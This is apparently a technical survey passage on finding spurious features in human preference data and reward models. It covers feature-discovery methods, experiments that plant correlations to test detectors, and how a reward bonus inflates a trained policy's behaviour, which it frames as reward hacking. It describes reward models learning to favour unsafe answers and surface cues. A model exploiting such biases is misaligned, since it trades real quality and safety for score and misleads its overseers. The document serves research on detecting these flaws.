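WIMHF, a method from Movva and colleagues, takes labelled preference pairs and returns a list of features described in plain English, each with an estimate of how much it changes a response's chance of being preferred.

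WIMHF first uses an embedding model to convert each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. WIMHF then subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder makes the difference easier to interpret. This is a small neural network that learns a set of features and reconstructs each input from only a few of them. Here it has 32 features and uses about four per pair, which encourages each feature to represent one common kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of it. Each dataset has its own autoencoder, trained without the labels.

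GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, GPT-5-mini applies it to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if GPT-5-mini's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed this check.

Finally, a logistic regression relates each remaining feature to the labels:

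P(response A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts the label when the responses have the same length.

As in the list example, a feature can predict the label even if annotators do not care about it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not affect annotators' choices, but point out that a model can learn them anyway.

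### What a dataset can measure

Labels carry information about a feature only if the feature differs between the two responses. If both responses always have lists, nobody can learn from the labels whether annotators like lists. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict the label "expressed preferences". Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so developers can examine them before paying for labels.

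PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used a single model, instructed to write four responses at a time with diverse values, and these differ more in content. PRISM therefore seems the better source of evidence about refusals, and Community Alignment about competing values.

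The study covered seven datasets: these two, Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 preference mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The table shows how much of the predictable signal the features recovered in five of the datasets. The second column gives the features' improvement in AUROC over guessing, divided by the improvement of a reward model trained on the same data.

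| Dataset | Share of signal recovered | Example of a feature | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 93% | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | 77% | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | 70% | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | 65% | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

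The average is 67%. The features achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, so most of the gap to the reward model comes from information the embeddings lack.

In HH-RLHF, that missing information accounts for much of what a reward model can learn. Some of it may be legitimate, such as whether an answer is right for its prompt, but it could also include spurious features that WIMHF can't find. WIMHF uses only the responses. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response modestly raised the embeddings' AUROC on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674.

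Two checks suggest that the features are meaningful. The first used written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. Of these explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The second compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the labels. Each method supplied its top ten features for each of five datasets, and 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the label, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the Arena voters' preference for unsafe responses, though it tended to find broader principles that WIMHF did not.

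### Reversing the votes against refusals

Refusal had the largest effect on win rates in Chatbot Arena. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, Movva and colleagues found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response.

To see how these votes affect a reward model, they reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a model on the result. With the original labels, the model's accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 was 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing 1,000 labels raised it to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other subsets stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

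This is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels and the reward model's behaviour changed with them. But it doesn't show what the model learned instead. The new model may recognize dangerous requests, or it may just add points for refusing. Scores on the safety subset may not distinguish the two, since refusing is often the right response there.

### Rules that a program can check

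*UNMASK* looks for features that a short program can detect. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each one as a line of Python that returns true or false. A second language model checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o repairs the code if necessary. The pipeline then removes duplicates and runs every remaining rule on every example.

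It then calculates an odds ratio for each rule and label. For preference data, this is the odds that a response with the feature is chosen, divided by the same odds for a response without it. A rule passes if the ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in both the discovery data and a held-out portion.

A further stage tests whether a trained model uses the rule. GPT-4o edits examples so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same, and the researchers measure how much the model's prediction shifts. They tried this on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules, and the pipeline selected ten. Of two older language models, BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. The test did not show that either model relied on the rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, but it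 used only 27 edited examples for that rule and could easily have missed a small effect.

On RewardBench 2, the pipeline ran without a reward model to test, so its results are associations only.

| Subset | Significant features | Example | Responses with it tend to be | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | chosen | 161 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
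| Off-topic answers (Focus) | 163 | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.0 |
| Precise instructions (Precise_IF) | 0 of 95 candidates | | | |

The paper's main text gives the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its full list gives it for the narrower rule in the table. Apologetic words alone have a ratio of 25.5. In the held-out data, every response that met the narrower rule was a chosen response, which makes the odds ratio infinite unless the calculation corrects for the empty category. The figure of 161 is therefore probably not a precise estimate.

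The Ties subset contains questions with several equally good answers. *UNMASK* presents its result as a rediscovery of the known correlation between length and reward. But longer responses usually get higher rewards, and in this subset they were more often wrong, so a reward model that scores longer responses higher would do worse on it.

The lack of significant features in Precise_IF is also ambiguous. Surface features may not predict the label there, or they may predict it in ways that GPT-4o's rules can't express.

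### A strong association can reflect a good reason

If someone asks for a stranger's home address, refusing makes the response good. For such requests, a refusal phrase should predict the label almost perfectly, and a reward model that ignored refusals would be worse.

In the list example, the answer with the list wins 82 of 100 pairs at p = 0.9, an odds ratio of about 21. The correct answer wins 90 of 100, an odds ratio of 81. An auditor who treated the largest odds ratios as the most suspicious would therefore examine correctness, the core feature, before the list.

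The same caution applies to the phrase "Let me help you solve this step by step". According to *UNMASK*, the Math subset rewards this opening over correctness, but the analysis doesn't measure correctness. The language models that solve more problems may just use the phrase more often.

The apology in a refusal is a better candidate for a spurious feature than the refusal itself. An auditor could score "I can't share her home address" with and without "I'm sorry, but" in front of it. If a reward model scores the apologetic version much higher, it relies on the apology. To find out whether the model also rewards refusals indiscriminately, the auditor would need to test it on harmless requests, for which a refusal is the worse response. The same test would help interpret the reward model trained on the reversed Arena votes.

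*UNMASK* includes a similar comparison on film reviews. The pipeline found words such as "superb" and "terrible" that predicted whether a review was positive, with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these features occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. The test edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so removing "superb" meant expressing the praise in another way. BERT's predictions hardly changed, which suggests that it was responding to the sentiment rather than to any particular word. This result comes from one training run of one model.

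### Explanations that survive two edits

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a trained reward model instead of a dataset. They train a second language model, the explainer, to read two responses with different scores and describe behaviours that might account for the difference.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair. To test each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers then use DPO to train the explainer to favour explanations that pass.

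Requiring both results protects against some of the rewriter's unintended changes. If the rewriter polishes every text, the score will rise even when it removes an irrelevant feature, so the explanation fails. Neither this requirement nor rewriting twice helps with changes that the rewriter makes only when it adds the feature.

For the reward model FsfairX, the best explainer's explanations passed both tests on new pairs 48.4% of the time, compared with 32.3% before the DPO training and 35.6% for GPT-4o. Explanations chosen from a fixed list of attributes passed 21.1% of the time.

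He and colleagues then looked for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 response pairs, they arrived at six candidates:

- padding an answer with redundant explanation
- using more polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own context
- adding neighbouring topics that the user did not ask about
- using more assertive wording
- giving precise levels of confidence

These features are more specific than "length" or "style", so they are easier to turn into counterfactual pairs. But 50 pairs can reveal only features that differ within those pairs, so the list may omit biases that are rare or specific to a topic.

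### Tracing a score back to training pairs

Influence functions work in the other direction, from a reward model's errors to the preference pairs that contributed to them. They estimate how the model's loss on a validation set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight:

influence of pair i = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, which shows how that pair pushes the model's parameters. gᵥ is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set. With this approximation, the researchers don't have to retrain the model without each pair in turn.

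*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested whether influence functions could detect biased labels. The researchers flipped preference labels to imitate annotators who favoured length or sycophancy, then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. They flagged every training pair whose influence exceeded a threshold. This method detected the biased labels better than every baseline method in both experiments.

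This result depended on the validation sets. To detect length bias, the researchers had to build a validation set free of it, so they already knew which feature they were looking for. An auditor with a more general validation set could read the flagged pairs and try to name what they have in common, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

Flipped labels are also easier to interpret than a correlation that arises from correct labels. Suppose an auditor applies influence functions to the model from the list example, trained at p = 0.9, using a validation set in which lists are equally common among correct and wrong answers. The pairs with the highest influence are those in which the answer with the list won although the model's estimate of correctness favoured the other answer. These pairs make up about 13% of the training data, but in 93% of them the annotators chose the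 right answer and the model's estimate was wrong. If the auditor treated the pairs as labelling errors and reversed their labels, most of the new labels would be wrong.

### Testing many candidates

If an auditor tests 100 features that have nothing to do with the label, about five will pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. The methods above generate dozens or hundreds of candidates, so auditors who use them need to guard against these false positives.

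WIMHF checks descriptions using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 32 features, each description needs a p-value below about 0.0016. *UNMASK* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the features that pass, and then repeats the test on held-out data.

RewardExplainer has a similar problem, because almost any edit will move a score slightly. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower the score, one in four irrelevant explanations would pass both tests by chance. Passing on many different pairs is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than passing on the pair that suggested it.

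Statistical corrections can't remove a real association that has an uninteresting cause. In the Ties subset, the names of the Hogwarts houses predicted the chosen response with an odds ratio of 3.6. *UNMASK* attributes this to topic-specific noise, and a single question about the houses could produce the association.

In a large dataset, even trivial associations become statistically significant. With 100,000 pairs, a feature that wins 50.5% of the time is more than three standard errors away from an even split. Auditors should look at an effect's size as well as its p-value. They should preferably measure it on new data, since the largest effects in a search tend to be overestimates. Researchers can also plant features with known effects to measure how often a method's discoveries are right.

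### Who decides that a feature is spurious

The four methods differ in where they look and in who makes the final judgment.

| Method | Source of candidates | Likely to miss | Who or what judges them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMHF (Movva and colleagues) | Differences between response embeddings | Correctness and fit to the prompt | People who read the descriptions and examples |
| *UNMASK* | Patterns that GPT-4o notices | Tone, topic and other features that short rules can't express | GPT-4o, then a model that checks the edits |
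| RewardExplainer (He and colleagues) | Response pairs with different scores | Features that rarely differ in the sampled pairs | GPT-5.5, which filters the candidates |
| Influence functions | Training pairs that increase validation loss | Faults that the validation set doesn't test | People who build the validation set |

Leaving this judgment to a language model is risky. *UNMASK* tells GPT-4o to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task, but it proposed sentiment words for a sentiment task and refusals for a safety benchmark. GPT-5.5 helped select the six candidate biases in RewardExplainer, some of which could be valuable in another setting. In He and colleagues' example of a precise confidence level, the answer includes "80–90% confidence" without any basis in the prompt. A user who asks for a weather forecast may need a probability.

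Researchers also disagree about whether a preference for structured answers is a bias. RM-Mistral-7B favours answers that break a solution into ordered steps, which He and colleagues regard as a real improvement in quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, included list-like structure among the features that may bias a reward model.

A clear preference in the data may not show whether a feature is spurious. Movva and colleagues thought it unlikely that the annotators in Community Alignment disliked sustainability as a topic, since 75% of them identified as politically centrist or left-leaning. The example pairs suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Penalizing it was reasonable for those prompts, but a reward model might also penalize it when a user asks how to reduce a household's emissions. Whether the feature is spurious therefore depends on the prompt,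 so people would have to judge counterfactual pairs for both kinds of prompt.

People disagree about some features, so no single way of scoring them will suit everyone. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns the majority's preference for bullet points will be wrong for those users, but ignoring formatting would make it wrong for most of the others.

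Treating a feature as spurious can make a reward model less accurate when people sometimes want that feature. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Bu and colleagues in which balancing response lengths in the training data weakened the correlation between reward and length. It also reduced overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

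## Varying the strength of a planted correlation to test a detector

For several leading reward models, comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than Reber and colleagues found by rewriting each response twice. There are good reasons to trust the rewrites more, but nobody can check either result because nobody knows how much those models really rely on length.

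The training data also can't show whether a model relies on a correlation. *UNMASK* examined two language models trained on the same sentence pairs and found that BERT relied on surface features associated with the label "contradiction", while RoBERTa did not.

Researchers can test a detector by planting a feature in the preference data at a rate they choose and training a reward model on that data. They measure how much the model relies on the feature by adding or removing it and recording the change in score. They then run the detector on the model and compare its output with the measured reliance.

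### A protocol for planting

A full test has seven steps.

1. Choose a feature that a program can add or remove without changing anything else, such as a fixed closing phrase.
2. Choose the share of pairs in which exactly one response has the feature.
3. Set the co-occurrence rate p to 0.5, so that the feature is equally common in better and worse responses.
4. Train a reward model on the data, preferably several times with different random seeds.
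5. Add the feature to new responses and average the change in score. This is the true reliance.
6. Run the detector on the model.
7. Raise p and repeat from step 4.

Three counts can then summarize the detector's results. A hit is when the detector flags a model that relies on the feature, and a false alarm is when it flags a model that does not. The third count is how often the detector correctly identifies the sign, meaning whether the model rewards or penalizes the feature.

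Step 5 is necessary because a model trained on planted data may not learn the feature, or may learn it only with some random seeds. Because p describes only the data, a detector should be judged against what the model learned.

The co-occurrence rate largely determines how much the model learns to rely on a planted feature, while the share of pairs that differ in the feature determines how many examples it can learn from. Suppose p is 0.9 in the list example. With unlimited data, the best-fitting weight on the list is 1.20 points if every pair differs in lists and 1.15 if only a tiny share do, so raising the share does not necessarily make the correlation stronger. But in a dataset of 1,000 pairs, a share of 1% leaves only ten that carry any information about lists.

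Moya and colleagues showed that a spurious feature can also gain weight in two ways, and changing p alone mixes them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) controls them separately in synthetic responses with ten core and ten spurious features. One setting makes the spurious features follow quality directly, and the other correlates them with the core features through noise unrelated to quality. The simulated annotators judge by quality alone, so any weight on a spurious feature is a mistake. Changing one setting at a time would show whether a detector detects both kinds of mistake.

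### Changing p in training or only in the audit set

The protocol above is a training sweep, which means it varies p in the training data. The model's reliance on the planted correlation should change with p, and a good detector's estimate of that reliance should change too.

In an audit sweep, researchers keep one trained model fixed and vary p, the strength of the planted correlation, only in the responses they use to examine the model. The model's reliance on the planted feature stays constant, so a sound estimate of that reliance should not change with p.

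The table shows an audit sweep for two models from the list example. One ignores lists, and the other, trained at p = 0.7, adds 0.50 points for a list. The detector is the average difference between the score of the answer with the list and the score of the answer without it.

| p in the audit set | Average lead, model that ignores lists | Average lead, model that adds 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.17 |
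| 0.3 | −0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 1.16 |

Counterfactual pairs would give 0 for the model that ignores lists and 0.50 for the model that relies on them in every row. An auditor who uses the average lead and flags any lead of at least 0.25 points in either direction would falsely flag the first model in four of the five rows. The auditor would also miss the second model's reliance on lists at p = 0.3 and p = 0.1, and at p = 0.1 the average lead has the wrong sign. Values of p below 0.5 are worth including because a sweep upward from 0.5 would not have revealed the misses or the wrong sign.

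These errors can go unnoticed when the audit set comes from the same data as the training set, because p then rises in both at once. As p goes from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the true reliance of the trained models rises from 0.50 to 0.80 to 1.20 points, and the average lead rises from 0.83 to 1.25 to 1.67. The average lead ranks the three models correctly even though it partly measures the data. On the same audit sets, it would also rise from 0.35 to 0.71 for a model that ignores lists.

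Neither sweep is enough by itself. A detector that always reports zero would pass any audit sweep, since its estimate never changes. The average lead would pass a training sweep if the audit set had p = 0.5.

### Three audit sweeps with film reviews and chatbot responses

Reber and colleagues used audit sweeps to test RATE, their method of rewriting each response twice. They compared it with an estimate based on a single rewrite and with the naive estimate, which is the average score of responses with a feature minus the average score of those without it.

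In one sweep, the researchers tested whether starting with a vowel affected an IMDB film review's score from the reward model FsfairX. The true effect should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and gradually increased the percentage of words with typos. Typos lower the score, so the naive estimate of this effect became increasingly negative.

The single-rewrite estimate was wrong in the same direction because GPT-4o also corrected the typos when it rewrote the text. RATE's estimate stayed near zero no matter how many typos the researchers added.

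Another sweep used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier instead of the reward model. The classifier scores how positive a review is, so the review's length should make little difference. The researchers sorted reviews into four groups by length and sentiment and drew 11 datasets from them, each with about 9,150 reviews. In every dataset, long and short reviews were equally common, as were positive and negative ones. The table shows four of the datasets. Its last column gives the naive estimate calculated for a classifier that scores every positive review 1 and every negative review 0.

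| Share of positive reviews that are long | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative | Naive effect of length with a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 0 |
| 70% | 3,201 | 1,372 | 1,372 | 3,201 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 4,117 | 456 | 456 | 4,117 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 | 1.0 |

The naive estimate moved strongly with the correlation in the experiment too. The RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout. The single-rewrite estimate was also near zero but became more negative as the correlation increased.

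The last dataset contains no short positive reviews, so comparing the original reviews can't separate the effect of length from that of sentiment. RATE can still produce an estimate because GPT-4o writes the missing short positive reviews.

The correct estimate in both of these sweeps was about zero, so a method that never detects anything would also have got it right. The remaining sweep tested helpfulness, which should affect the reward. The researchers took 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and estimated the effect of helpfulness on scores from the reward model ArmoRM as they increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate grew with the correlation. Both estimates based on rewriting stayed almost constant, and RATE's varied less.

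These results are good evidence that correlations in the audit set don't distort RATE much, but weaker evidence that its estimates are the right size. If the rewriter added detail only when it wrote a list, as in the invented example earlier, RATE would overestimate the effect by the same amount at every value of p, so varying p in the audit set would not reveal the error. To find it, researchers would need a feature with a known nonzero effect, and the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM is unknown.

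Typos are also an easy case for RATE, because GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it is rewriting the text. None of the sweeps changed any training data, so they can't show whether RATE's estimate rises in proportion to how much a model has learned to rely on a feature.

### How little planted data a reward model needs

Zhang and colleagues built their training data from UltraFeedback preference pairs, first deleting every example that contained the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then added varying small numbers of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected response was the same text with the format removed. For each number of added pairs, they trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the format. A model that ignores the format should score the formatted version higher about 50% of the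 time, with ties counted as half.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, a training batch of 128 pairs contains about one planted pair on average, yet the win rate for lists rose by more than 26 points and the rate for bold text by more than 30. Most of the increase for lists came with the smallest amount, while the rate for bold text changed little until the amount doubled from 0.35% to 0.70%. With 200 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of up to 7 points, which is too small to explain the large jumps but leaves the exact shape of the curves uncertain.

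The small percentages of pairs are less surprising given how strong the correlation was. The researchers had deleted all the other examples with lists, so whenever only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred. Natural data would usually contain some preferred responses without lists and some rejected ones with them, so the same 0.70% might have much less effect.

The planted pairs also differ from the list example because the two responses in each pair had the same content, so the label rewarded the list itself. This imitates a case where annotators like lists, rather than one where lists happen to accompany correct answers. The researchers also produced the training and test pairs by the same process of removing the format, so the reward model may have learned to recognize text from which a list had been removed, which could account for some of the measured preference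 for lists.

Before any biased pairs were added, the model already favoured bold text slightly, at 57.5%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting all examples with a pattern does not fully remove the bias. But the difference from 50% is only just larger than the margin of error. If it is real, it may come from the language model they built the reward model on. Researchers who plant a correlation should measure the model's initial preference before attributing any reliance on the pattern to the planted data.

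### Comparing training methods at two levels

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training method affects how much harm a planted feature does. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the good responses, and with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from responses marked as good or bad without needing pairs. Using three sizes of Llama model, nine planted patterns and two levels of "spuriousness", 10% and 90%, they trained 162 models to test.

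Some of the patterns were irrelevant words or details. In one dataset, only the correct answers to questions about a passage contained a date that had nothing to do with the question. Other patterns restricted the data to an unusually narrow range, such as arithmetic problems whose answers were all between 1 and 5.

Increasing the strength of the planted correlation from 10% to 90% did not have a consistent effect. Accuracy dropped sharply on the passage questions when the planted pattern was to answer "no answer" every time, but arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly for many models. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning in arithmetic but worse on most of the passage tasks, where they scored about 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that no method is best in every situation.

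The 10% and 90% levels refer to how much of the data contains the pattern. Where the pattern is present, it appears in the correct response and not in the wrong one, so the correlation is perfect at both levels. In the list example, changing this share hardly affects the best-fitting weight, which may be one reason the results changed so little in some tasks. An experiment with co-occurrence rates of 0.6 and 0.9 would instead vary the strength of the correlation.

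The study also measured the models' accuracy, not how much they relied on the planted correlation. A model could add a pointless date to every answer and still be correct, or it could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to dates, such as having few examples of how to answer a question because it was trained mostly on "no answer". Comparing each model's probability for the same answer with and without the date would have shown more directly what it had learned.

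*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained with different shares of corrupted preference labels. Accuracy on preference pairs did not reveal the corruption, but statistical tests on the differences between the models' scores did. When the tests combined models from several random seeds, they detected corruption even at 10% of labels. With a single model, detection was reliable from 20%. Testing only one high level of corruption would not have revealed this difference in sensitivity.

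### A footnote mark in a collection of jokes

A planted feature can also test whether a detector wrongly flags good features. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used one to check a procedure that sorts criteria for judging text into those that measure quality and those that are spurious. Their data included popular and unpopular jokes from Reddit, and they added a footnote mark to the end of 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones.

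They report how well each criterion predicts popularity as an AUC (also called AUROC). This is the probability that a random popular joke scores higher on the criterion than a random unpopular one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.50.

In 46.75% of pairs (0.55 × 0.85), only the popular joke has the footnote mark, and in 46.5%, both jokes or neither have it. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.4675 + 0.465 / 2 = 0.70. The jokes differ in the mark in 53.5% of pairs, and the popular joke has it in 87% of those, so the protocol's p is about 0.87.

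Spangher and colleagues wrote two criteria that respond to the mark, one describing it literally and the other disguising it as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". A language model scored the jokes on both, and on two real quality criteria for comparison. The researchers then recalculated each AUC separately for jokes with and without the mark. The table also gives the share of each criterion's variation that length, formatting and the mark could explain.

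| Criterion | AUC, all jokes | AUC within groups | Variation explained by surface features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mark, disguised | 0.70 | 0.50 | 89% |
| Planted mark, literal | 0.71 | 0.50 | 100% |
| The reveal is present and easy to locate | 0.59 | 0.59 | 5% |
| The point survives as a quotable line | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3% |

The fall to 0.50 is expected, because a criterion that responds only to the mark can't distinguish between jokes that all have it. The quality criteria predict popularity as well within the groups as they did before, so the mark does not explain their predictive success.

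The researchers repeated the test with the jokes' dates, selecting popular jokes mostly from later years. Date alone then had an AUC of 0.75, which fell to 0.53 among jokes from the same period. They flagged the date but none of the other 180 criteria in their collection.

One of their tests failed to detect the footnote mark. The test scrambles the words of each joke and checks whether a criterion still predicts popularity. If it does, the criterion probably depends on vocabulary or length rather than on how the joke works. Scrambling moved the mark away from the end of the joke, where the planted criteria required it to be, so their AUC fell to 0.51, as it would if they depended on how the joke works.

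The statistical tests caught both planted criteria, but they flagged only 6 of the 68 unplanted criteria that the researchers regarded as spurious, a hit rate of 9%. Anyone who judged the tests by the footnote mark alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how well they work. The tests flagged none of the 112 unplanted quality criteria, which suggests a low rate of false alarms.

To identify the other 62, the procedure needed a language model to judge, from each criterion's meaning, whether it concerns the quality of the joke or only how someone selected or recorded it. Spangher and colleagues argue, as Eisenstein does, that statistics can't replace this judgement. The model classified all nine criteria in the validation test correctly, including the disguised one. Its results on the 68 spurious criteria are weaker evidence, since those labels seem to come from the project's own earlier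 audit, which used the same kind of judgement.

In the test within groups, the researchers also knew to separate the jokes by footnote mark because they had added the marks themselves. An ordinary auditor would not have that knowledge. The experiment examined criteria for predicting popularity and did not measure how much a reward model trained on the altered jokes would rely on the marks, so it covers the detector's half of the protocol but not the training sweep.

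### When the tester does not know what was planted

Research on images had already shown how much this knowledge matters. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared with only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

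They confirmed that each model had learned its signal before testing any detector. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. A model counted as spurious if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. These thresholds gave clear examples of both kinds but excluded the models in between, which are harder to classify and which a sweep over p would include.

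The detectors were three kinds of explanation method. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an image that affected the prediction. Concept activation measures how much the prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. Training point ranking uses influence functions to list the training images that most affected the prediction.

When the researchers knew which signal to look for, feature attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background. Feature attribution also produced false alarms, suggesting that normal models relied on a signal they did not use. To imitate a user who did not know about the signal, the researchers compared explanations of ordinary images from spurious and normal models, and none of the methods could reliably tell the models apart.

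They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier. No explanation method helped participants identify the faulty models unless the researchers had told them about possible spurious signals. Even then, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals.

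*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanation methods when the signal is unknown, and concluded that some may be effective after all. The disagreement illustrates that a detector's apparent success depends on the scoring rule as well as on the planted feature.

### How planted features differ from real ones

A footnote mark is either present or absent, but many real features, such as length, vary by degree. A reward model might favour longer answers up to 400 words and penalize them after that. Adding one fixed sentence to every response would measure the effect of only one change in length. Researchers could plant different amounts of a feature, but they would then need to choose a realistic relationship between the amount and the label.

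Planted features are also easier to separate from the rest of the response. Removing a footnote mark leaves the joke intact, so researchers can measure the mark's true effect cleanly. With a feature like length, people may disagree about how much of the effect is spurious. Planting a cleaner feature avoids this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Even a simple planted correlation can change the task. In one published example from Shuieh and colleagues, an arithmetic problem includes an added instruction to divide the result by 20, to keep the answer between 1 and 5. Training on such problems changes both the questions and the range of answers, and either could cause a change in the model's accuracy.

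How easily a feature is learned may also matter. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a fixed mark in a fixed position is very simple, so a model may rely on it sooner and more strongly than on something like a confident tone. However, a confident tone, unlike a mark planted only in the preference data, may already have been associated with good answers in the language model's pretraining text.

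A detector with a good detection score may not be the most useful one. In an image-classification experiment with deliberately corrupted labels, Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, found that a method with a higher AUROC could leave more than twice as much of the damage after retraining as a method with a lower AUROC.

Researchers can make planting experiments more realistic by having one person plant the features and another run the detector without knowing what they are. Some of the models should contain no planted correlation, so that the second person can't assume there is something to find. This would test whether a detector works without a hint, but only on features that the first person had thought of. The results for the 68 unplanted criteria suggest that such features may be much easier to detect than others.

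## From learned correlation to reward hacking

A counterfactual test can show that a reward model adds 1.20 points for a list, but not how many lists a language model will write after training on those scores, which also depends on how strongly the training optimizes for a higher score. Even a bonus too small to decide most comparisons between two answers can change most of the answers the trained model writes.

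### How a bonus changes the policy

As in the derivation of DPO, the usual goal is a policy π that earns high scores but stays close to the starting model π₀. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β is again the price of that movement. The policy that maximizes this objective gives response y to prompt x the probability

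π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Papers often write π_ref for the starting model and shorten the formula to π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β).

Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If one response scores 1.20 points higher and β is 0.5, the policy's odds of writing it rather than the other are e^(1.20/0.5) = e^2.4, or about 11, times the starting model's odds.

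Suppose that 20% of the starting model's responses to a prompt have lists, and that lists are independent of content, so responses with and without them are equally good. Everything else that affects the score then affects both groups equally, so it cancels too. The odds of a list rise from 0.25 to about 2.76, which means 73% of responses have lists, with no gain in quality.

The table gives the share of responses with lists for two of the reward models from the list example, again starting from 20%.

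| β | A list adds 0.80 points | A list adds 1.20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 31% |
| 1 | 36% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 97% |

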